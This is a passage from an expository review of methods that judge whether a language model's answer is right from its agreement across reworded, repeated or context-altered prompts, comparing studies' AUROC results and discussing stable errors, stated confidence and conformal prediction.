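In *Strength in Numbers* (2023), Gwenyth Portillo Wightman and colleagues proposed estimating a language model's confidence from the agreement between its answers to differently worded prompts. Yang, Chen and Pitas tested the idea on rewritten multiple-choice questions in 2024. SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification), another 2024 method, changes the question, the model's general instructions or the randomness of its replies.

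*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) explains that SPUQ changes the question because repeating it mainly shows how much the model's answers vary. Changing it also shows how sensitive the answers are to small differences in the input, which is supposed to reveal gaps in the model's knowledge that repetition can miss.

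SPUQ's score for the original answer y₀ to the question x₀ is a weighted agreement rate:

C = Σᵢ sim(y₀, yᵢ) · sim(x₀, xᵢ) / Σᵢ sim(x₀, xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the answer to the reworded question xᵢ, and sim measures how similar two texts are. Suppose four rewordings have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the original, and only the last one gets a different answer. If we count each answer as simply the same or different, the score is 2.6/3.2, or 81%, compared with an ordinary agreement rate of 75%. The disagreement counts for less because that rewording was further from the original question.

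### Cross-Contextual Consistency

In their Cross-Contextual Consistency method, Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence before a question without changing the question's wording. They drew 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measured the distance between the two sets of answers.

Their distance, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets. If two answers count as either identical or different, and the largest possible distance is scaled to 1, it becomes

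D = √(½ · Σ (p_c − p′_c)²),

where p_c and p′_c are the shares of answer c without and with the added sentences. If a model answers "Emma" 27 times out of 30 without them and 15 times with them, and "Victoria" otherwise, then D is 0.4 and the consistency score is 0.6.

With only 30 answers in each set, a model that guesses at random usually won't get a perfect score, even if the added sentences don't affect its guesses. If the model answers "Emma" half the time in both conditions, the two shares will differ by about 0.10 on average by chance, and the score will be about 0.90. A model that always answers "Emma" scores 1. Unless the calculation corrects for chance, the score therefore also measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, which is what resampling agreement measures. This may partly explain why the score predicts correctness.

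Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The table shows the average AUROC:

| Benchmark | Added context | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore, biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval, programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
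| SimpleQA, factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Added context did better than resampling on every benchmark, by 0.015 to 0.079. Results varied far more between benchmarks than between methods. On the statistics questions, none of the scores was much better than chance on average, though added context reached 0.753 for GPT-4.1.

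Calibration improved most on SimpleQA, where the error fell from 0.393 with resampling to 0.166 with added context. Most of the models got most of these questions wrong, often while repeating the same answer, so resampling agreement greatly overstated the probability of being right.

The method's own designers reported these averages, which hide differences between models. On SimpleQA, added context did worse than resampling for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1 (0.742 against 0.762) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.827 against 0.838). More than a quarter of the total gain on that benchmark came from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.942. That model was almost never right, so its AUROC depends on very few correct answers.

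The score may also have benefited from using 60 answers, if resampling agreement used only the 30 answers to the original question. This advantage is probably small, because Wu and colleagues found that a model's measured behavior settled after about 20 answers.

They conclude that the score generally becomes more informative as models get larger. Its AUROC rose on four of the six benchmarks from the smallest Llama model to the largest, but fell from 0.851 to 0.806 on HumanEval and from 0.942 to 0.674 on SimpleQA. These results give little reason to assume that the method will work better on more capable models.

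Wu and colleagues report that much smaller models could write the added sentences almost as effectively as GPT-4.1, and that a simpler measure of the distance between the two sets of answers preserved most of the signal. They acknowledge that their set of models and benchmarks is limited.

### Did paraphrasing really do worse?

In the table, paraphrasing does worse than plain resampling on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the meaning of a question. Such paraphrases are a real problem, but the paper's detailed results give reason to doubt the comparison.

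On SVAMP, paraphrasing has an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower than resampling for each of the 16 models. Its scores on two other ranking measures are also exactly 0.020 lower for every model, and its calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher. On SimpleQA and HumanEval, the difference varies between models, but for any one model it is the same size on all four measures, apart from rounding.

The paraphrasing figures look like the resampling figures with a fixed adjustment. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce this pattern, because calibration error and AUROC measure different properties and have no reason to change by matching amounts. Without an explanation for the pattern, the paraphrasing figures are poor evidence that rewording a question is less informative than repeating it.

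### A comparison by outsiders

Wang and Zhang's test is more independent because it compared 24 methods that other researchers had proposed. They used four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They took 500 open-ended questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (combining several facts) and CoQA (questions asked during a conversation).

The resampling methods used five answers to the same question, while the rewording methods used the original question and four rewritten versions. All these methods judged the same set of final answers, so differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison.

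SPUQ had an average AUROC of 0.776, sixth among the 11 methods based on resampling or rewording. The nine resampling methods ranged from 0.761 to 0.783. InvE, the other rewording method, compares the similarities among the questions with the similarities among the answers. It came last, with 0.756.

These methods also use different rules for comparing answers. SPUQ uses embedding similarity, as does the closest resampling method, Semantic Embedding Uncertainty. SelfCheckGPT, the best resampling method, uses an entailment model to check whether the repeated answers contradict the original. Averaging Wang and Zhang's results over the four models gives:

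| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, similarity of answers | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Resampling, similarity of answers | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Resampling, contradictions | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |

When both methods used similarity to judge agreement, rewording did better for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but worse for all four on CoQA. This may be because a question in a conversation depends on what came before, so a short follow-up such as "Where?" is hard to reword without adding an interpretation.

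Checking for contradictions improved resampling by about 0.02 on average, more than rewording did. Wang and Zhang suggest that answers can be similar overall but still differ in a name or a date. Neither rewording method used a contradiction check, so the study did not test whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

The overall differences are small, and a gap of 0.01 between AUROCs averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset could easily be due to chance. A single AUROC measured on 500 questions typically has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04. The more consistent result is that rewording helped on two kinds of question and hurt on another.

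### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can also output its confidence as a number. Wu and colleagues found this nearly useless, with average AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.542. On SVAMP, four of the 16 models had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 and a calibration error equal to their error rate, which are the results a model would get if it gave 100% confidence for every answer.

Wang and Zhang got much better results from stated confidence, even when they asked the model only once. Their four ways of asking had average AUROCs between 0.698 and 0.771. In the best one, the model lists several possible answers, plus "none of the above", and gives them probabilities that add up to 1.

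Differences in prompting may explain part of this conflict. Wu and colleagues required models to reply with only an answer and a number from 0 to 100. Wang and Zhang's models wrote out their reasoning first, and the best method also made them consider alternatives. But the two studies also used different models and questions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Stated confidence became more useful when Wang and Zhang asked for it repeatedly. They grouped the answers by meaning, averaged the confidence within each group and chose the group with the highest average:

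| Method | Sampled replies per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Listing answers with probabilities, once | 1 | 0.771 |
| SPUQ | 5 | 0.776 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 0.783 |
| Listing answers with probabilities, repeatedly | 5 | 0.825 |

A single well-designed request for the model's confidence was therefore about as informative as agreement across rewordings. Repeating that request was clearly better than either rewording or repeating the question without asking for confidence.

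A method called SteerConf did equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.826. It asks the same question under different instructions, which range from telling the model to be very cautious to telling it to be very confident. Its score is the product of three numbers: the average stated confidence, a measure of how steady that confidence is, and the share of replies that give the most common answer. The score is high only if the model gives the same answer and remains confident under all the instructions.

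The scores can be misleading even when they rank answers usefully. With SteerConf on CoQA, GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of the questions correctly, but the calibration error was 0.44. Wang and Zhang think the model probably reacted too strongly to the most cautious instruction. A user who rejected every answer with a score below 0.8 would have discarded many correct ones.

The newest models in these correctness comparisons, such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but only on the statistics questions. These results therefore can't show how well agreement predicts correctness for the strongest models of 2026.

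### Unstable answers and difficult problems

Disagreement may mean that a problem is difficult, even if the model has solved it. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics datasets, HARP and E2H-AMC. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong.

Each problem had seven versions that should have the same answer, including a rephrasing, a dialogue, a table of the answer options and a Chinese translation. The score for each problem was the share of the 21 possible pairs of replies that agreed.

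In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly chose option E for the original problem. Across seven new versions, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two. Of the 21 possible pairs of versions, one agrees on E and three agree on A, so the score is 4/21, or 19%. The agreement rate with the original answer is 2/7, or 29%. Any test that required most versions to agree would have rejected this correct answer.

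The next table shows how closely four measures tracked difficulty. A correlation of 1 means a measure ranks the problems in order of difficulty, and 0 means the problems it ranks higher tend to be neither harder nor easier.

| Measure | E2H-AMC | HARP | E2H-AMC, right answers only | HARP, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between versions | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
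| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Uncertainty about individual words | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

Agreement across changed versions of a problem predicted correctness slightly better than semantic entropy, which measures agreement across repeated answers to the same problem. This agrees with Wang and Zhang's results on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. But the length of a single solution predicted correctness about as well as either measure, and it requires no extra answers. The averages cover four models for the first two measures and eight for the others, so the small differences don't establish a ranking.

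The last two columns show that correct answers were less stable on harder problems. Keeping only answers with high agreement will therefore tend to discard a model's correct solutions to hard problems, which may be the ones a user most needs.

### Conformal prediction with paraphrases

A user can't work out from an AUROC how often the accepted answers will be right. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time.

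The basic version has three steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers. For each one, record 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Choose a threshold high enough to cover 90% of these scores, with a small correction for the number of questions. With 99 questions, it is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new question, return every option whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

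If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but bad probabilities lead to large sets.

Rewording a question can change which options are in the set. If the threshold is 0.85, an option needs a probability of at least 0.15. A model might give an option 0.20 under one wording and 0.08 under another, so the option would be in the set only under the first wording.

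Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, reduce this dependence by combining the scores from several paraphrases. Their method can take the plain average, give more weight to paraphrases that the model represents similarly to the question, or use the worst score. Using the worst score protects against a difficult wording, but one bad paraphrase can distort the result.

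Xin and colleagues tested the method on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, with 10,000 questions from each. The share of sets containing the correct answer was generally close to the target, and the sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on the model's raw probabilities. Most of this reduction came from a small network they trained to predict the correct option from the model's internal representation. The paraphrases mainly made the results more stable across different wordings of a question.

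The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies to the average over many questions. Sets for easy questions could contain the correct answer 99% of the time and sets for hard ones only 70%, with an overall rate of 90%.
- It covers the whole set. If the set contains four options, the user still doesn't know which one is right.
- It requires new questions to resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. A threshold based on school examinations may fail on questions from patients.
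- It needs a fixed list of options. Xin and colleagues gave every question six, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to free-form answers.

If users reword their questions but the questions used to set the threshold keep their original wording, the guarantee also assumes that paraphrasing a reworded question produces the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. This is a stronger condition than preserving the meaning. A paraphraser that replaces exactly one word each time would violate it, even if every paraphrase had the same correct answer, because a second round can replace another word and produce wordings that the first could not.

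The main version also cannot be used with models available only through an interface, because the additional network needs the model's internal representation. Xin and colleagues describe an extension for such models.

### The cost of asking again

Khan and Fu's test needs up to six queries for each answer, and Wang and Zhang used about the same number for most of their comparisons. Cross-Contextual Consistency, as Wu and colleagues tested it, needs 60 answers to each question and a model to write the added sentences.

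Comparing the answers can also take a lot of computation. Sixty answers form 1,770 pairs, and an open-ended task needs some way to decide which pairs match. Wu and colleagues made tens of millions of comparisons, so they used a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, running on their own hardware.

For each new question, Xin and colleagues' method requires writing paraphrases and running the model on each one to obtain its internal representation. The method also requires labeled questions to train the additional network and set the threshold, but this preparation is needed only once for each model and type of question.

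More queries don't necessarily improve the prediction. On SimpleQA, using 30 answers from GPT-4.1 with added context gave a slightly lower AUROC than resampling alone. Wang and Zhang found that asking five times for a list of answers with probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.054 over asking once. SPUQ, which asks five differently worded questions, raised it by only 0.005 over the same single request.

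## When does the signal mislead?

A consistency test can accept a wrong answer that stays the same across neighbors and reject a right answer that changes. As the Bayesian examples showed, adding more neighbors fixes neither problem if the test requires full agreement.

### Errors that survive repetition

Tan and colleagues counted how often language models repeat a mistake. They recorded the answer a model gave with the randomness switched off, then sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called a wrong first answer a stable error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

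Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones on science and general-knowledge questions, but about as many stable errors or slightly more. The tests covered five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion.

Agreement becomes less useful as models improve if the number of stable errors, meaning wrong answers that stay the same across the neighborhood, doesn't fall. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a larger model gets 200 wrong, with 100 stable errors each. If right answers never change, rejecting every answer that changes lowers the small model's error rate from 40% to 14% (100 of 700), but lowers the larger model's only from 20% to 11% (100 of 900).

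The number of stable errors also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which favors the most likely words more strongly than the usual setting of 1. Suppose an answer depends on one word, and at a temperature of 1 the model picks the wrong word 90% of the time and the right word 10%. All 15 samples would be wrong 21% of the time. At 0.5, it would pick the wrong word 98.8% of the time, and all 15 samples would be wrong 83% of the time. Some of the errors counted as stable would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

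*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a temperature of 1. In a graduate course, 53 students each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other in 77% of the results, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 62% and 36%. GPT-4.1's answers agreed more often, but its majority answers were no more accurate overall (48% right, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1-mini).

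### Testing detectors on stable errors

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could detect stable errors. For each model, they compared a set of right answers and inconsistent errors with a set of right answers and the same number of stable errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
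| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal features | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy collapses partly because the stable errors were selected for agreement among samples, which is what semantic entropy measures. If every stable error has zero entropy, a right answer can only tie with an error or look less certain. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the right answers had zero entropy.

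Two of the study's eight results for semantic entropy were slightly above 0.5, so some stable errors must have had an entropy above zero. The classifier's drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative than these scores, because Tan and colleagues didn't use internal features to select the errors. In their internal features, too, stable errors apparently resemble right answers more than inconsistent errors do.

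### Does rewording expose stable errors?

Tan and colleagues only repeated the original question, so some of the stable errors they found might have changed if they had reworded it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *SAC3*. They asked GPT-3.5 "Is 3691 a prime number?" several times, and it always answered no, although 3691 is prime. The model answered yes when they asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or asked whether its only factors are itself and one.

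The model's yes-or-no answer stayed the same when the question was repeated, but its reasons changed. Two replies gave 7 and 13 as factors of 3691, and another gave 7 and 19. Comparing only the yes-or-no answers would miss this warning.

In the full test, a language model writes ten equivalent versions of a question and discards any it judges to have a different meaning. The test then compares question-and-answer pairs instead of answers alone, because "Is 3691 prime? Yes" agrees with "Does 3691 have other factors? No". The table compares this test with asking the original question ten times:

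| Questions | AUROC, repeating | AUROC, rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The nearly perfect results are weak evidence, partly because Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves. Every number in the first set is also prime, so the correct answer is always yes. A model that answered yes to every reworded question would score 1.0 even if it could not tell whether a number is prime. The questions about senators have the same weakness, because the correct answer is always no.

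HotpotQA and Natural Questions are better tests because the questions are open-ended and GPT-3.5 produced the wrong answers itself. Rewording the questions raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on both. Wang and Zhang later found smaller gains on two kinds of question and a loss on a third. Both comparisons mixed stable and inconsistent errors, so they don't show what share of stable errors rewording can expose.

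Ding's results suggest that many errors also persist when a model's instructions change. Students wrote their own prompts to test GPT-4.1 on GPQA questions. For 28% of the questions, every student who tested the model on that question got at least 80% agreement and at most 30% right answers. However, an average of only 2.5 students tested each question, and the questions stayed the same. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

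Changing the order of the options had a larger effect. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions in two ways. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same option under every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35%. Part of the agreement on the original questions therefore came from a preference for certain positions. However, shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini.

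### Why models repeat the same mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, but they didn't test either explanation. If many texts repeat a misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model could give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

If widespread misconceptions were the main cause, we would expect models trained on similar text to repeat the same errors. But Llama 3.1 70B made the same stable errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made them. This suggests that many stable errors have causes specific to one model, though it doesn't rule out misconceptions, because the larger Llama model may have learned to reject some of them. The answer about 3691 also doesn't look like a misconception copied from text, since the model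 gave inconsistent factors for the number.

Reasoning at length before answering may also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with a reasoning mode switched on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions without a fixed set of options, the models gave 43% to 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning on as with it off.

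Because the weights stayed the same, extra knowledge can't explain the increase. In the Bayesian formula, reasoning raises b, the probability that a wrong answer survives a repetition. It may also raise a, the corresponding probability for a right answer, so a higher b alone doesn't prove that agreement became less informative. Even so, agreement rates from the two modes need separate thresholds. Althoubi also reports a case in which a high probability for the answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

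Ding also suggests that training a model to give responses people prefer may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. This would fit the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but the models differ in other ways, and Ding didn't identify the cause.

### Asking a second model

If stable errors differ between models, a second model can catch errors that the first would repeat indefinitely. Suppose 83% of the answers that pass repeated tests are right and the rest are stable errors. Suppose also that a second model repeats 80% of the right answers but only 10% of the errors. Its agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by eight, raising the probability to about 98%. If the second model repeated 40% of the errors, its agreement would raise the probability only to 91%.

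The 9.6% overlap is encouraging, but it counts only errors that Llama also repeated in every sample. Llama may have given the same wrong answer as Qwen in some samples on other questions, so one Llama reply per question could match more than 9.6% of Qwen's stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B is also five times as large as Qwen2.5-14B, and a second model closer to Qwen's size might share more of its errors.

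Ding looked for shared errors among more recent models. The table compares GPT-4.1 with three Anthropic models on 46 GPQA questions. The last column is an estimate of how often the models would pick the same wrong option by chance, given each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
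| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The overlap with Haiku and Sonnet is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for Opus is less clear. The models usually gave these shared wrong answers with high agreement, so requiring each model to be consistent wouldn't have removed most of them.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with 9.6%, because they leave out questions that the second model answered correctly. GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, so each Claude model repeated roughly a quarter to two-fifths of GPT-4.1's errors. That is still much higher than 9.6%, but with only three wrong options per question, models can choose the same one by chance. A mistake in the answer key would also make correct models appear to share an error. On one question, all four models chose the same option, which differed from the official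 answer. The comparison is a reason to distrust agreement between companies' models, but it can't show that errors have become more widely shared over time.

A weak second model can also make the test worse. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of Guanaco-33B, an open model, instead of with GPT-3.5's own answers to reworded questions. This lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.727 on Natural Questions, though it raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.880 on HotpotQA. For the questions about senators, the second models often declined to answer. Checking against two of them caught only 21% and 46% of the planted errors, while rewording caught 97%.

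Tan and colleagues instead give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then train a small classifier to predict from the second model's internal features whether the answer is right. Combining this classifier with one that uses the first model's features raised the average AUROC on stable errors from 0.81 to 0.86 across four models and two sets of questions.

This also works for a black-box model if the second model is open and there are labeled answers for training the classifier. For stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the features of Llama 3.1 70B alone gave an AUROC of 0.874, and adding Qwen's own features raised it only to 0.879. Much of the benefit may come from the larger model's greater knowledge. A user who can run that model could also ask it the question directly.

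### Right answers that change

Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from four benchmarks. They report that for some models, on up to 23% of questions, the answer to the original wording received a different label from the majority of answers across all wordings.

This figure counts every changed label, but not every change is between right and wrong. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, all of them are. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from right to wrong on 18 of 129 problems and from wrong to right on 12, for a mismatch rate of 23%. On TruthfulQA, answers could also be labeled "not attempted". Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23% there too, but only about half of the changes were to or from a right answer. The rest were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

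Stronger models lost fewer right answers when the majority answer over all wordings was used instead of the original answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its right answers and GPT-3.5 lost 41.5%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4.1 lost 1.9% and GPT-3.5 lost 6.9%.

A test that requires full agreement is less forgiving than a majority vote. The next table shows how often at least one wording changed the label:

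| Model and questions | Accuracy | Label changed, originally right | Label changed, originally not right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 22.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 33.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SimpleQA | 15.7% | 44.2% | 22.6% |
| GPT-3.5, SimpleQA | 9.1% | 78.7% | 45.8% |

In the last two rows, right answers were less stable than the others. This resembles the earlier result for questions with two possible answers, where right answers are less stable when accuracy is below one half. But the labels miss some instability, because a switch from one wrong name to another still counts as "incorrect". Comparing the answers themselves would detect that switch, so it could still separate right answers from wrong ones.

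Faulty paraphrases account for some of these changes. When people checked pairs of GSM8K problems, their judgments matched the automatic checks 92.4% of the time. Each problem had about eight paraphrases on average. If each paraphrase had an independent 7.6% chance of changing the problem, about half the problems would have had at least one faulty paraphrase. That alone could explain many of the right answers that changed under at least one wording.

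When GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. Stricter checking therefore removed a third to a half of the measured instability in the two stronger models, so Faghih and colleagues' conclusion that it leaves the pattern unchanged holds only for GPT-3.5.

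Yu and colleagues also tried five rewordings of each question. GPT-5 lost about 10% of its right answers on SimpleQuestions under a single rewording, and 26% under at least one of the five. If the rewordings had acted independently, the loss under five would have been about 41%. The smaller loss suggests that GPT-5 tends to lose some facts under many different wordings, while it recalls others reliably.

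Ordinary rewording also caused many errors in smaller models. On TruthfulQA, three models lost 30% to 34% of their right answers when an untrained model reworded each question once, compared with 46% to 55% when the rewording came from the program that Yu and colleagues had trained to cause failures. The questions that caused failures were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't, so a user couldn't easily recognize them in advance.

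Faghih and colleagues tried to recover lost answers by having a model write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-3.5's share of right answers from 9.2% to 12.3%. But its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's share of right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

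### Training models to answer consistently

Training can stabilize wrong answers as well as right ones. Rewarding agreement without checking correctness is risky, and Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed when it was trained this way.

Yu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on reworded questions from SimpleQuestions, and measured both its accuracy and its consistency on right answers. The table shows results for new questions, each reworded up to eight times:

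| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over rewordings | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| Questions right under every rewording | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Questions right under some rewordings | 32.2% | 18.5% |
| Questions right under no rewording | 61.7% | 64.6% |

Accuracy rose by about 5 points, but the share of questions answered correctly under every wording nearly tripled. If the model got one rewording right, the chance that it got all of them right rose from roughly 29% to 64%. A test requiring full agreement would therefore reject far fewer right answers. The share answered correctly under every wording also rose when three other models wrote the rewordings, and on PopQA, another set of factual questions, so the gain wasn't limited to the style of question used in training.

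At the same time, the model could no longer answer some questions that it had previously got right under at least one wording. Yu and colleagues interpret the results as better use of existing knowledge rather than new knowledge. But they didn't measure whether the model also repeated its wrong answers more often, so the results don't show whether agreement became a better sign of correctness.

Suppose that before training the model gave the same wrong answer under every wording on 10% of the questions. Together with the 6.1% that it always got right, these are all the questions with full agreement, so a fully consistent answer would be right 38% of the time. The table shows what could happen after training:

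| Questions with the same wrong answer throughout | Chance that a fully consistent answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10%, as before | 63% |
| 28% | 38% |
| 40% | 30% |

Agreement becomes less reliable if the share of these errors grows by a factor of more than 2.8, which is how much the share of questions that the model always gets right grew. A user who sees only the answers can't tell whether this has happened, because the model looks more consistent than it did before training either way.
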